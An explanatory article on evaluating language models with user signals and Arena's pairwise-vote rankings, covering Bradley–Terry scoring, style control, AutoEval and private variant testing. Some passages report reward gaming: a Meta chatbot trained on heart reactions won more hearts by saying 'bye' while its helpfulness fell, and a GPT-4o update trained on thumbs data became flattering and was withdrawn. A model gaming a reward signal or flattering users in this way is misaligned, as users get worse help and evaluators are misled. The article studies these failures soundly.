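# Using user preference and engagement signals to evaluate language models

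## What user signals are and what evaluators do with them

User signals are records of how people judged or used a language model's output. Some are judgements that a company asked for, such as a thumbs-up. Others record what users did, such as copying a paragraph or returning the next day. Companies and researchers use these signals to compare models, decide whether to release a new version and find faults. They also train models on the signals, which makes the same signals harder to use for evaluation.

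Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The product shows two drafts side by side and she picks the left one, which is a pairwise vote. The draft gives the wrong date for the breakdown, so she clicks thumbs-down and types a correction. She copies the new version into an email, then stays for twenty minutes to ask about tenants' rights, which lengthens the session. The next day she comes back with the landlord's reply. Of these six signals, the thumbs-down counts against the model, while the copying and the return count in its favour.

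### Sorting the signals

An elicited signal is a judgement that someone asked or invited the user to give. A behavioural signal is a record of what the user did. Either kind can apply to one answer or a whole period of use.

| | About one answer | About a period of use |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited | pairwise vote, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, emoji reaction | satisfaction survey |
| Behavioural | corrected or repeated prompt, copied text, time spent reading | session length, active days, return the next day |

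A complaint typed into the chat doesn't fit neatly into the table. It belongs with the behavioural signals because nobody asked for it, but it also states a judgement outright. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI)'s *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025), written for recommender systems (the software that picks the posts or videos a user sees), treats these as separate matters. It has separate scales for whether a preference is inferred or stated, how clear the signal is, and how much effort and deliberation it involves.

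Elicited signals about a single answer concern quality most directly, but they are scarce. A pairwise vote requires showing someone two answers. Arena, the public voting platform for AI models, is built around such votes, but in ordinary use people mostly see one answer at a time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are always on the screen, but few people use them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such feedback. The share of messages that receive feedback is smaller still. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the model's messages on Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji.

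Behavioural signals about one answer are far more common than clicks on a rating button. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 65 clicks on the dislike button, against 10,337 repeated prompts and 4,773 rephrasings. They also counted 199 complaints, 187 dismissals and 756 "skims", where the user's next message came within 30 seconds and too soon for the length of the answer. The count depends heavily on what is treated as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, but they counted requests for missing detail, such as a label on a chart's axis.

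The meaning of these traces is less certain. Hong and colleagues point out that a user may share an answer out of satisfaction or to complain about it. The tenant's copying shows that she found the letter usable, but it doesn't show that every date in it was right. Some products can also track what users do with the text afterward. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* recommends measuring how much text users keep after accepting a suggestion, and the edit distance (roughly, the number of changes that turn one text into another) between the suggestion and what remains.

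A company can collect signals about a period of use without asking users for anything, so it has them for every user whose visits it can link together. These signals are also the least direct evidence of the quality of any particular answer. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper on a shopping assistant, gives typical definitions: the average time on the response page, the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end, and the share of users who return within the same week or within seven days. A long session can mean that the user is interested or that they are having trouble. A return is less likely to be accidental, and KGI counts long-term retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, among the clear signals. Retention seems less clear for a chatbot, because people may come back out of habit or because an employer pays for it.

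The two levels are loosely connected. Han and colleagues looked at which new users of Meta's chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day answers that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, adjusted for a few other features of first-day use.

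A company can use surveys to ask users directly about a whole period, as often as it likes, but Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frequent requests for feedback made users less satisfied.

### Why evaluators want them, and why they hesitate

The main alternative to user signals is offline evaluation, which runs a model on a fixed set of stored prompts without live users. A human or AI grader scores the answers by a standard that users did not set. Microsoft accepts such tests for early development but holds that they cannot assess how a change affects people's experience of the product. Han and colleagues similarly object to relying on expert annotators who follow written guidelines, because ordinary users may have different priorities.

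Some experimental evidence suggests that users know things graders miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models revise them, with or without a comment from a simulated user. A small model removed the error 77.9% of the time with the comment and 42.7% without it; for a larger model the figures were 95.6% and 86.3%. When the larger model had fixed the error only with the comment, a stronger AI judge shown both revisions preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. The figure for real conversations was 34%, but it deserves less weight because the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human labels.

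The hesitation arises because each of these signals is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. No log records whether the letter was good for the tenant. Offline scores are proxies too, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges this about the company's own tests. Evaluators are therefore choosing between proxies that fail in different ways, and user signals have several characteristic failures.

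One problem is who responds. Microsoft warns that thumbs ratings come in small samples from people who do not represent other users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, gives the same warning about its own data, in which 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 and 73.4% in November were thumbs-up. It treats the trend as informative but the level as not comparable with general traffic. In the typed feedback that Liu and colleagues labelled, praise was rare and most comments were negative. The products and dates differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but an evaluator who saw only the thumbs ratings would think users much more content than one who saw only the typed feedback.

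Users' ratings can also change over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and it fell. This is thin evidence, because the p-value was .045 and the study tested several ratings. The explanation from the interviews is more persuasive than the statistic. Later events gave people information that did not exist when they first rated the answer. For example, a tenant who gets help with a letter can't tell whether it worked until the landlord replies.

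Some feedback reflects what one user wants rather than the general quality of the response. A user may reasonably complain that a pasta recipe should have been vegan, but the next person who asks for one may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI classifier that labeled only 47.9% of the corrections in their real conversations as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. People who build products with language models seem to know about this problem. In the interviews behind *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), seventeen practitioners described collecting user feedback, and six questioned the usefulness of simple thumbs or stars.

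Another practical drawback is that a developer has to show users a new version to learn how they react to it. Microsoft describes "shadow" experiments that run the new version on live prompts but display only the old version's answers. Showing only the old answers makes these experiments safe, but it also means they yield no user reactions to the new version.

### Four uses of one thumbs-down

The tenant's click can enter an evaluation in several ways. The developer might run an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. If the developer picks the version with fewer thumbs-down per thousand answers, that rate is a ranking criterion, a measure used to order models or select the best candidate. If the developer instead sets a maximum rate in advance and refuses to ship any version above it, the rate is a release condition, a result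 that a model must reach before release regardless of how well it does on other measures.

An engineer might instead open the conversation, find the wrong date and look for other letters with wrong dates. This uses the click as a diagnostic, a measure for finding and investigating problems rather than for ranking models. Finally, the developer can use the thumbs-down as a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely than others during training. In this case, training would make answers like the rejected draft less likely.

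How much bias in user signals matters depends on how evaluators use them. To diagnose a problem, they can start from one click by an unusual person, because somebody then reads the conversation. Rankings, however, use totals. Random assignment evens out who clicks, but the totals still mix dislike of errors with dislike of proper refusals. Han and colleagues found that users seldom react warmly to refusals, even when refusing is right. Training a model with these signals as a reward teaches it that preference.

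Training on a signal also weakens it as a test. Before training, a low thumbs-down rate is fair evidence of good answers, since a main way to avoid complaints is to make few mistakes. But training reinforces every way of avoiding complaints, including flattery, so after training an evaluator can't tell from a low rate which of them produced it. OpenAI added thumbs data to the rewards behind its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. Its reasons were sound, since, in its words, "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But its A/B tests also tracked thumbs data, so the update was tested partly on a signal it had been trained on.

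Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict whether a response would receive a Love reaction, shown as a heart. Across ten chatbot versions, none of which Meta had directly optimised for hearts, the average prediction on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. They concluded that the score could help to block bad releases, alongside other checks. Then they used it as a reward. At the heaviest weight they tried, Love reactions rose 28% in a live test, while helpfulness, as scored by a separate model trained on annotators' preferences, fell 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to leave hearts on farewells. The score still correctly predicted a rise in reactions, but that rise no longer meant that responses were more helpful. Developers who want to keep using a signal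 as a test therefore have good reason not to train on it.

### What web search had already learned

Search engine operators faced the question of what user behaviour means some twenty years earlier. They had plenty of click data and wanted to know whether it could replace asking people. In 2005 Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, compared behavioural signals with what searchers reported. According to Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, that study found that session length was associated with satisfaction over a whole session, and that a combination of signals, including reading time and how the user left the results page, predicted the relevance of a single result well. But Kelly and Belkin found in 2004 that reading time varied so much between people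 and tasks that, on its own, it did not indicate relevance.

Joachims and colleagues gave students ten questions to answer with Google, tracked their eye movements, and had separate judges rank the results by relevance. Students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To test whether this was simply because Google had put the better result first, the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students. Students who clicked only one of the pair chose the top link 15 times to 1 when the judges thought it better, and still chose it 10 times to 7 when the judges thought the second link better. This effect of an option's place on the page, apart from its merit, is called position bias. The researchers attributed it to trust in the search engine.

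In a further experiment, students saw the whole list in reverse order, and they then clicked on results that were, on average, less relevant. A click therefore meant something like "the best of what I saw", and its value as a signal depended on the other results shown. The same caution plausibly applies to a thumbs-up from someone who has only ever used a weak chatbot.

The remedy was to treat a click as a comparison between links rather than as approval. People mostly scan from the top, so a searcher who skips the second link and clicks the third has probably seen both and preferred the third. A click on the top link yields no comparison, which excludes the clicks due mostly to position. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Swapping or reversing the results made no significant difference. The study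 was small, with usable eye-tracking data from 29 students in its first phase and 16 in its second. Its reasoning drew on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they want.

Search companies also had reason to use behaviour to improve search results as well as measure them. In *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, Agichtein, Brill and Dumais used behaviour as an input to the ranking. This improved the order of the top results in a test with 3,000 queries and 12 million user interactions.

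A chatbot usually gives one answer instead of ten links, and Chang and colleagues note that it produces almost no clicks of the kind search engines record. They instead recorded the mouse and eye movements of paid workers comparing two answers side by side. Predictions from the text alone matched the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, little better than chance, and adding the movements raised this to 64%. Position still affected how the workers read. They read the left answer faster than the right one and focused on different parts of the text depending on the side.

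## How side-by-side votes become a ranking

Chang and colleagues had to infer from eye and mouse movements which of two answers a reader preferred, but visitors to Arena state their preference directly. They write their own prompts, compare two anonymous answers and vote, and Arena turns the votes into a public ranking of models. The ranking method has to account for pairs of models that are rarely compared, voters who can't decide, answers that win votes because of how they look, and users who want different things.

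### From a prompt to a counted vote

Suppose the tenant enters her request for a letter in Arena's Battle Mode. The site chooses two models, sends them her prompt, and shows their drafts side by side without names. She can continue the conversation with both models before she votes for the left draft, the right draft, "tie" or "both are bad". Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the site reveals the names after the vote and picks new models for her next message.

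Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the platform in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over numerical scores because thousands of strangers would not score by the same standard. They also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mention a model or its maker, so that people vote on the answer rather than the brand. For the same reason, votes count only if users cast them before the models' names appear, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Votes from a separate mode, in which users choose the two models themselves, don't count toward the rankings. Some of the anonymous models are pre-release versions.

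On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, up from about 50 models and 240,000 votes in January 2024. Arena has separate rankings for web development, search, questions about documents and images, and making and editing images and video. Its ranking of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, doesn't use pairwise votes. The research firm Sacra puts the total for the whole platform at 82 million votes by June 2026, which probably includes many that don't count toward any ranking.

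### The Bradley–Terry model

A plain win rate would overrate any model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, avoids this by giving each competitor one score and deriving every win probability from the difference between two scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula.

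Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood. Given any set of scores, the formula yields a probability for each vote that users actually cast. The best scores are those that make the whole record of votes as probable as possible, which means maximising

log-likelihood = sum over all votes of log P(winner beats loser)

The best scores reproduce the observed win rate exactly when there are only two models, but with hundreds of models they are a compromise between many results. They also predict win rates for pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 3, and B beats C at the same odds, the scores imply that A beats C at odds of 16 to 9, or 64% of the time.

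Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, and many people still call its scores Elo scores. Elo updates both players' ratings after every game, so the final ratings can depend on the order of the games. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar voting platform for questions about scientific literature, gives this as the reason for preferring Bradley–Terry. Chess ratings should give recent games more weight because players improve or decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so it makes sense to fit all its votes at once.

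The chess scale survived the change. As Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, set it out, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Here A and B are the two scores in points. One unit of the original score therefore equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Only differences between scores matter, so Arena also has to fix one point on the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of Arena's calculation that set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 points.

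On this scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. Suppose A wins 571 of 1,000 votes against B, with no ties. The standard error of A's win rate is √(0.571 × 0.429 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 54.0% to 60.2%, which corresponds to a lead of about 28 to 72 points. So a thousand votes are enough to show that A is ahead, but not whether the lead is modest or large.

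The best models are much closer together than this. On 22 November Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second model and 34 more than the fifteenth. By the formula, it should win about 51% of its votes against the second and 55% against the fifteenth. If only votes between the top two models counted, it would take roughly 9,500 of them for the 95% interval around a 7-point lead to exclude zero. Votes against other models also help to estimate the gap, but most users would struggle to notice a difference this small.

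### Uneven pairs and ties

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. In an early sample that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo was compared with an older GPT-4 2,564 times, while Gemini Pro was compared with Llama 2 13B only 30 times. This was deliberate, because a vote between two similar models resolves more uncertainty than a vote between two models when one is clearly better. The paper's sampling rule favours the pairs for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, while their rule needed 4,400. The reduction was much smaller for the scores that determine the ranking, from 17,200 votes with random sampling to 16,400 with the rule.

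To correct for the uneven sampling, Arena weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, so votes on rare pairings count for more. The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation, and without them the scores would fit best for the pairs Arena had shown most. If the formula were exactly right, every pair would lead to the same scores and the weights would make little difference. In December 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, released the code behind its rankings as a package named Arena-Rank, which included a reweighting feature meant to treat models with few votes fairly.

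The formula allows only wins and losses, so ties need a workaround. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, so each tie pulls the two scores closer together. If A wins 57% of the decisive votes against B but a fifth of all votes are ties, A's effective win rate is about 56%, and its lead shrinks from 50 points to 40. Dropping ties instead would keep the 50-point lead but discard the evidence that users often saw no difference.

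This treatment also loses the distinction between two good answers and two useless ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, show that the distinction matters. They analysed 1.26 million Arena votes between pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties stayed level. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so voters had become harder to please without changing which model they preferred.

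That is good evidence for asking people to compare answers rather than grade them. It also exposes a small problem. If "both are bad" counts as a tie, the measured gap between two unchanged models will shrink as voters get pickier. The ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough to use, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

### How ranks are assigned when scores overlap

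Each score comes with a confidence interval, which Arena computes by a method that gives valid intervals in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula is only approximately true. In October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave a version of Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 1,484 ± 7 after 9,408 votes. It shared first place with another model because the leaderboard at the time gave the same rank to models whose scores could not be told apart using the intervals.

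Arena changed this in November 2025. Its *Ranking Method* (2025) gives every model a unique "raw rank", based on its score alone, and a "rank spread" that shows the uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. With invented scores for three models, the result looks like this:

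| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,510 | 1,505–1,515 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,503 | 1,498–1,508 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,497 | 1,492–1,502 | 3 | 2–3 |

Arena says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule can hide clear differences. In the table, A and C could each be second, so their spreads overlap, even though A's entire interval is above C's. Comparing the intervals themselves is safer, but it can still miss significant differences. If two independent scores each have a margin of 5 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 7 points, so an 8-point lead would be statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. Some caution is still justified, because with hundreds of models a few leads will look significant by chance.

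Huang and colleagues also tested the stability of the rankings by searching for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model, then refitting the scores to confirm the change. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough, which would be one or two votes in a set of 50,000. They chose the most influential votes with hindsight, and losing a few at random would rarely have the same effect. They also found that sensitivity depends on how close the scores are. The result shows that first place can be a near tie, which is usually missing from headlines about a new leader.

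### Style control

Confidence intervals measure the noise in people's votes, but not which qualities people are voting for. A well-formatted answer may win because it is easier to read or because it merely looks thorough. In August 2024 Arena introduced a correction called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

The method first measures how the two answers in each battle differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It divides the length difference by the answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

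These measurements enter the regression as extra variables alongside the models' scores. With length alone, the formula becomes

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + g × (relative difference in length)

The procedure estimates the length effect g at the same time as the scores. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in length. Across many battles between the same two models, it can compare those in which A's answer was longer with those in which it was shorter. Arena then ranks the models by their scores a and b, leaving out the style term.

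Suppose two models are equally good but one writes answers twice as long, so the relative difference in length is 0.33. If g is 0.6, an invented value, the longer answers have a log-odds advantage of 0.2 and win 55% of the votes. Style control removes the 35-point lead that the model with longer answers would otherwise appear to have.

Of the features Li and colleagues measured, length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026), a third-party listing, describes the style-controlled ranking as the default view of the text leaderboard in October 2026.

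Style control removes the average advantage of the features it measures, but not of others. In 2025 Arena added emoji count and tone to the controls, and the ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. The list of possible features has no obvious end, and for each new one someone must decide whether it is decoration or part of a good answer.

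The correction can also remove too much. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. A regression on past votes can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the explanation, so the corrected score may give a model too little credit for a useful explanation. The basic method also estimates one length effect for all prompts, so it can't account for users wanting an essay in one case and a single date in another. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is observational and propose randomised trials. Such a trial could, for instance, show people long and short versions of the same content.

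Style control also doesn't correct for errors that voters miss. If a fluent but false answer beats one that is at least as long, the win still counts in full toward the model's score. In July 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.

### How crowd votes compared with expert votes

The original evidence that ordinary voters notice substance comes from a small check in the 2024 paper. Chiang and colleagues took 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the prompts and unlabelled answers to two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, and asked them to check facts with a search engine. Each judgement took three to five minutes. The crowd's votes agreed with the experts' 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the opponent. The experts agreed with each other in 90% of the battles against Llama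 and 79% of those against GPT-3.5.

The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the shortfall to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But the test was easy because GPT-4 Turbo was much better than its opponents, and judges who nearly always favour the same model will agree often even if they never agree about the hard cases. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against Llama and 89% of the first expert's. Two people voting independently at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The crowd and that expert agreed 72.8% of the time. In the other comparisons, agreement exceeded chance by 5 to 12 percentage points.

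The crowd and the experts picked the same overall winner, which is what matters most for a ranking, but they differed on the size of the gap. Converted into points, the crowd's votes put GPT-4 Turbo about 250 points ahead of Llama, and the experts' votes put it about 330 to 370 ahead. This fits the explanation that ordinary voters miss some errors, since random voting mistakes pull win rates toward 50%. However, the evidence is old and comes from models hundreds of points apart, so it can't show whether crowds and experts would rank today's leading models in the same order.

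### When one score is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model places all language models on a single scale, but users' preferences don't always fit on one. For example, three equally large groups of users might rank three models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no single set of scores can represent such a cycle. If all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

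Arena's votes contain some cycles, but there is little sign that they distort the ranking much. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied voting theory to 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models. It found a cycle among three weak models, GPT4All 13B Snoozy, RWKV-4 Raven and ChatGLM 6B, but otherwise its rankings mostly matched Arena's. That cycle may be noise, since there were so few votes per pair.

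Differences between groups of users are a more serious problem, because they can mislead without producing a cycle. Suppose 60% of tenants find model A's letters slightly better than model B's. The other 40% live where A's account of the law is wrong, and would lose money by relying on it. Even if all of them spot the error and vote against A, A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 points, because a vote records which answer someone preferred but not how much was at stake. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that when preferences depend on circumstances the data do not record, and all pairs are equally likely, Bradley–Terry orders options by their average chance of winning, not by their average value to users.

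Pairwise votes alone can't identify the groups either. A 60% win rate could come from a population that splits 60 to 40, or from identical users who each pick that model 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying these hidden types requires people to rank at least three answers rather than compare two.

It is possible to calculate a ranking for each voter instead, and Gârbacea and colleagues did so for 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes. The correlation between a person's own ranking and the overall one averaged only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals. I would not read the numbers that way. → 

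The average participant contributed 59 prompts across 20 models, or about six battles per model, so each score has a margin of error of nearly 300 points. Both correlations come from the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 is due to the method of calculation rather than anyone's taste. A fairer test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than with the crowd's votes.

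Arena's main response to varied needs is to rank models separately by category, such as coding, mathematics, language or occupation. One model's advantage over another can vary widely between tasks. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a version of itself against Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Ranking by category leaves fewer votes for each ranking, and a category with a tenth of the votes has confidence intervals about three times as wide.

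*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) goes further by estimating Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt. To rank models for one person or company, it averages the predicted win rates over the prompts they have used, then fits new scores to those averages. This can resolve a conflict between programmers and poets, because they write different prompts, but it helps less with two tenants who type the same request and want different letters.

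### AutoEval and predicted votes

A new model needs thousands of votes before its score settles. On 30 July 2026, Arena began publishing provisional scores before those votes are in. Arena's *Introducing AutoEval to the Arena leaderboards* (2026) describes a reward model, trained on millions of past votes, that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts a numerical score for how much people would like the answer.

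To score a new model, Arena samples real prompts and existing answers from the live site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference into a predicted vote, such as a 60% chance that the new model wins. Arena then combines these predictions with the human votes on other models and fits the ranking scores as usual. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

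Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The predicted ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the live one. In comparisons between more than 40 models, it picked the better model over 90% of the time when their true scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap exceeded 15 points. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from mediocre ones on the first day. It is less useful for deciding which model is best, because the top scores are so close. In the text ranking of 22 November, no two neighbours among the top 15 were more than 8 points apart.

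Predicted votes are also less informative than real ones, because a person can react to something new, whereas the reward model can only extend patterns from earlier votes. Its predictions are least reliable when a new model writes in an unfamiliar way, which is also when a fresh opinion would be most valuable. Arena describes human preferences as a moving target. The stable comparisons that Chen and colleagues found are reassuring, but they concern old models whose answers did not change.

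More predictions don't solve this. Mistakes by a thousand separate voters partly cancel out, but a thousand predictions from one reward model repeat the same errors. If past voters overlooked false statements in confident answers, the reward model has learned not to penalize them. Its predictions also don't come from someone who has a stake in the answer or later experience of using it.

Developers who train on similar predictions face a further risk. Han and colleagues' experiment with heart reactions shows that a signal can keep rising during training while helpfulness falls. Arena (2026), however, reports that it trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev using explicit criteria and a reward drawn from 5 million votes, and that the model then reached second place in the live ranking. Human voters evidently liked the results, so the reward at least partly matched their preferences. Developers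 can use live votes to check whether a predicted score still matches people's preferences, but not whether those preferences track quality.

For a model that reaches the public leaderboard, that check happens within days or weeks. Arena also suggests using AutoEval to shortlist candidates before paying for a full live evaluation. If the reward model underrates a candidate that people would have liked, that candidate may never receive a human vote, and nobody will discover the mistake.

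## What vote rankings measure besides quality

A model can rise in Arena's ranking without giving better answers. Its developer may have tested many versions and published the one with the luckiest score, or tuned the model to write in a way that voters like. Someone may have planted votes, or voters may have missed the model's mistakes. Researchers have estimated the size of most of these effects, and Arena disputes some of the estimates.

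### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, look at the scores and then choose which version to release. Every score contains some random error, so the version with the highest score has probably had some good luck. Suppose a lab submits N equally good variants, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of s points. The expected score of the best one is

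true score + c(N) × s

where c(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The error s shrinks as votes accumulate. Against evenly matched opponents and without ties, it is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, 6 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. The expected gain from luck alone, in points, is then:

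| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

These gains can't turn a mediocre model into a leading one, but they are large compared with the 7 points that separated first and second place in November 2026.

In practice, variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error of each measured score is 6 points, the best-scoring variant will appear about 18 points above the average. About 13 of those points are real and 5 are luck.

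*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much private testing took place. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected battles in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. They also found 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for image questions, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic labs. The attributions are approximate because models don't always answer questions about who made them consistently.

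They also ran an experiment on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The platform, then called LMArena, published a point-by-point reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a lab exploits ordinary noise when it publishes the better of two scores.

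LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, put the effect for identical submissions at no more than a tenth of the claimed size. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table above gives 14 for that case, which ties would lower, so the two calculations roughly agree. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, a lab would need scores with a standard deviation of 27 points. Noise can't produce that much spread after a few thousand votes, so the variants would have to differ in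 how much voters liked them, and most of the gain would be real.

LMArena added that the remaining bias vanishes as new votes arrive, which is true but may take a while. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, an 11-point bias shrinks only to about 7 points. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the bias immediately, and Arena has shown that it can recalculate scores this way. In July 2026, it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to reflect only votes from 1 July onward, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which gives no reason for the change.

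The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. LMSYS (2024), which ran the platform at the time, did restrict the public leaderboard to publicly available models. Both accounts may be accurate, since a practice open to everyone can still mainly benefit companies that know about it and have many variants to test.

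Arena has since changed some of its rules. The policy that LMArena (2025) published that May explicitly allows all developers to test several variants. If a developer tests more than ten at once, the score stays "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes come in. In September, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced a "preliminary" tag for every model that had gone through anonymous testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and set a strict cap on private variants, for example three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, includes neither measure. Developers still receive the results privately, and the only limit is Arena's capacity.

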